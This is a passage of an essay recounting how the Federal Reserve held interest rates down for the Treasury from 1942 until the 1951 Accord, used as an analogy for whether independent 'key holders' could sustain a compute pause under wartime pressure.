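In April 1942, at the Treasury's request, the Federal Reserve promised to hold the interest rate on short-term government debt at 3/8 percent. It also kept long-term rates at or below 2.5 percent. Romero's *The Treasury-Fed Accord* explains that the Fed had to buy whatever government debt other investors didn't want at those rates. It paid with newly created money, and so lost control of the money supply. Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951, and why is it important?* describes the Fed as having ceded its power over interest rates to the Treasury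 until 1951. Hetzel's *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord* notes that the Fed had also held rates down in the First World War.

Federal Reserve governors already had fourteen-year terms and for-cause protection when they agreed to keep interest rates low during World War II, and the president didn't have to threaten anyone. Marriner Eccles, the chairman, would have preferred higher taxes along with wage and price controls, but he and his colleagues thought winning the war mattered most. Key holders from a country at war would probably reason the same way, and legal protection is of little use to officials who agree with the government.

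The low rates outlasted the war. Consumer prices rose by 17.6 percent between June 1946 and June 1947, so money that earned 3/8 percent over that year lost about 15 percent of its buying power. The Fed wanted to raise rates, and in 1947 it did get a higher rate on the shortest debt. But President Truman and his Treasury secretary, John Snyder, wanted to protect people who had bought war bonds, because old bonds sell for less when new ones pay more. A twenty-year bond paying 2.5 percent loses about 7 percent of its value if new ones pay 3 percent.

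The Korean War began in June 1950. That August the Fed failed to get the Treasury's agreement but raised some short-term rates anyway, including the rate on one-year debt, from 1.25 to 1.375 percent. Truman complained in a letter, and in October the Fed promised no further increases for the time being, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRASER timeline, *Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord of 1951*. By February 1951 prices were rising at an annual rate of 21 percent.

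On January 31, 1951, Truman called the Fed's whole rate-setting committee to the White House. The next day his staff released a letter implying that the committee had promised to support the government's borrowing, which it hadn't. Eccles, a Fed governor, gave the press his own notes of the meeting without asking his colleagues. Another governor, James Vardaman, publicly took the president's side. Hetzel, interviewed in Marketplace's *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern* (2022), says the Treasury then realized that Congress would no longer support it. The Fed told the Treasury that from February 19 it would stop holding rates down, and the two announced the Accord on March 4. Under this agreement, the Fed would support the price of five-year notes for a short time and then leave the bond market alone.

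The Korean War was still going on, so the defender has a point. Fixed terms also helped, because Eccles kept his seat as a governor after Truman refused to reappoint him as chair in 1948, which is why he was in the room. A signer who loses the leading post should likewise keep a vote.

The Federal Reserve had advantages that a key holder would lack. Shoppers could see the harm from low interest rates in food prices, whereas a key holder might wrongly sign for a year without any visible harm. The Treasury lost only some of its cheap credit and could still pay for the war, while a pause would take computing power away from the army. The Fed could also compromise on five-year notes.

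The timing is even less encouraging, because a pause of one or two years would have ended long before the Fed won full control of interest rates. The Fed won the dispute 28 weeks after it raised rates in August 1950, but by then five and a half years had passed since the end of the Second World War. Despite the win, the White House forced the Fed's chair, Thomas McCabe, to resign within weeks and replaced him with William McChesney Martin, who had negotiated the Accord for the Treasury. Martin unexpectedly proved to be a firm defender of stable prices, so the Fed kept its control of interest rates partly because the president had misjudged him.
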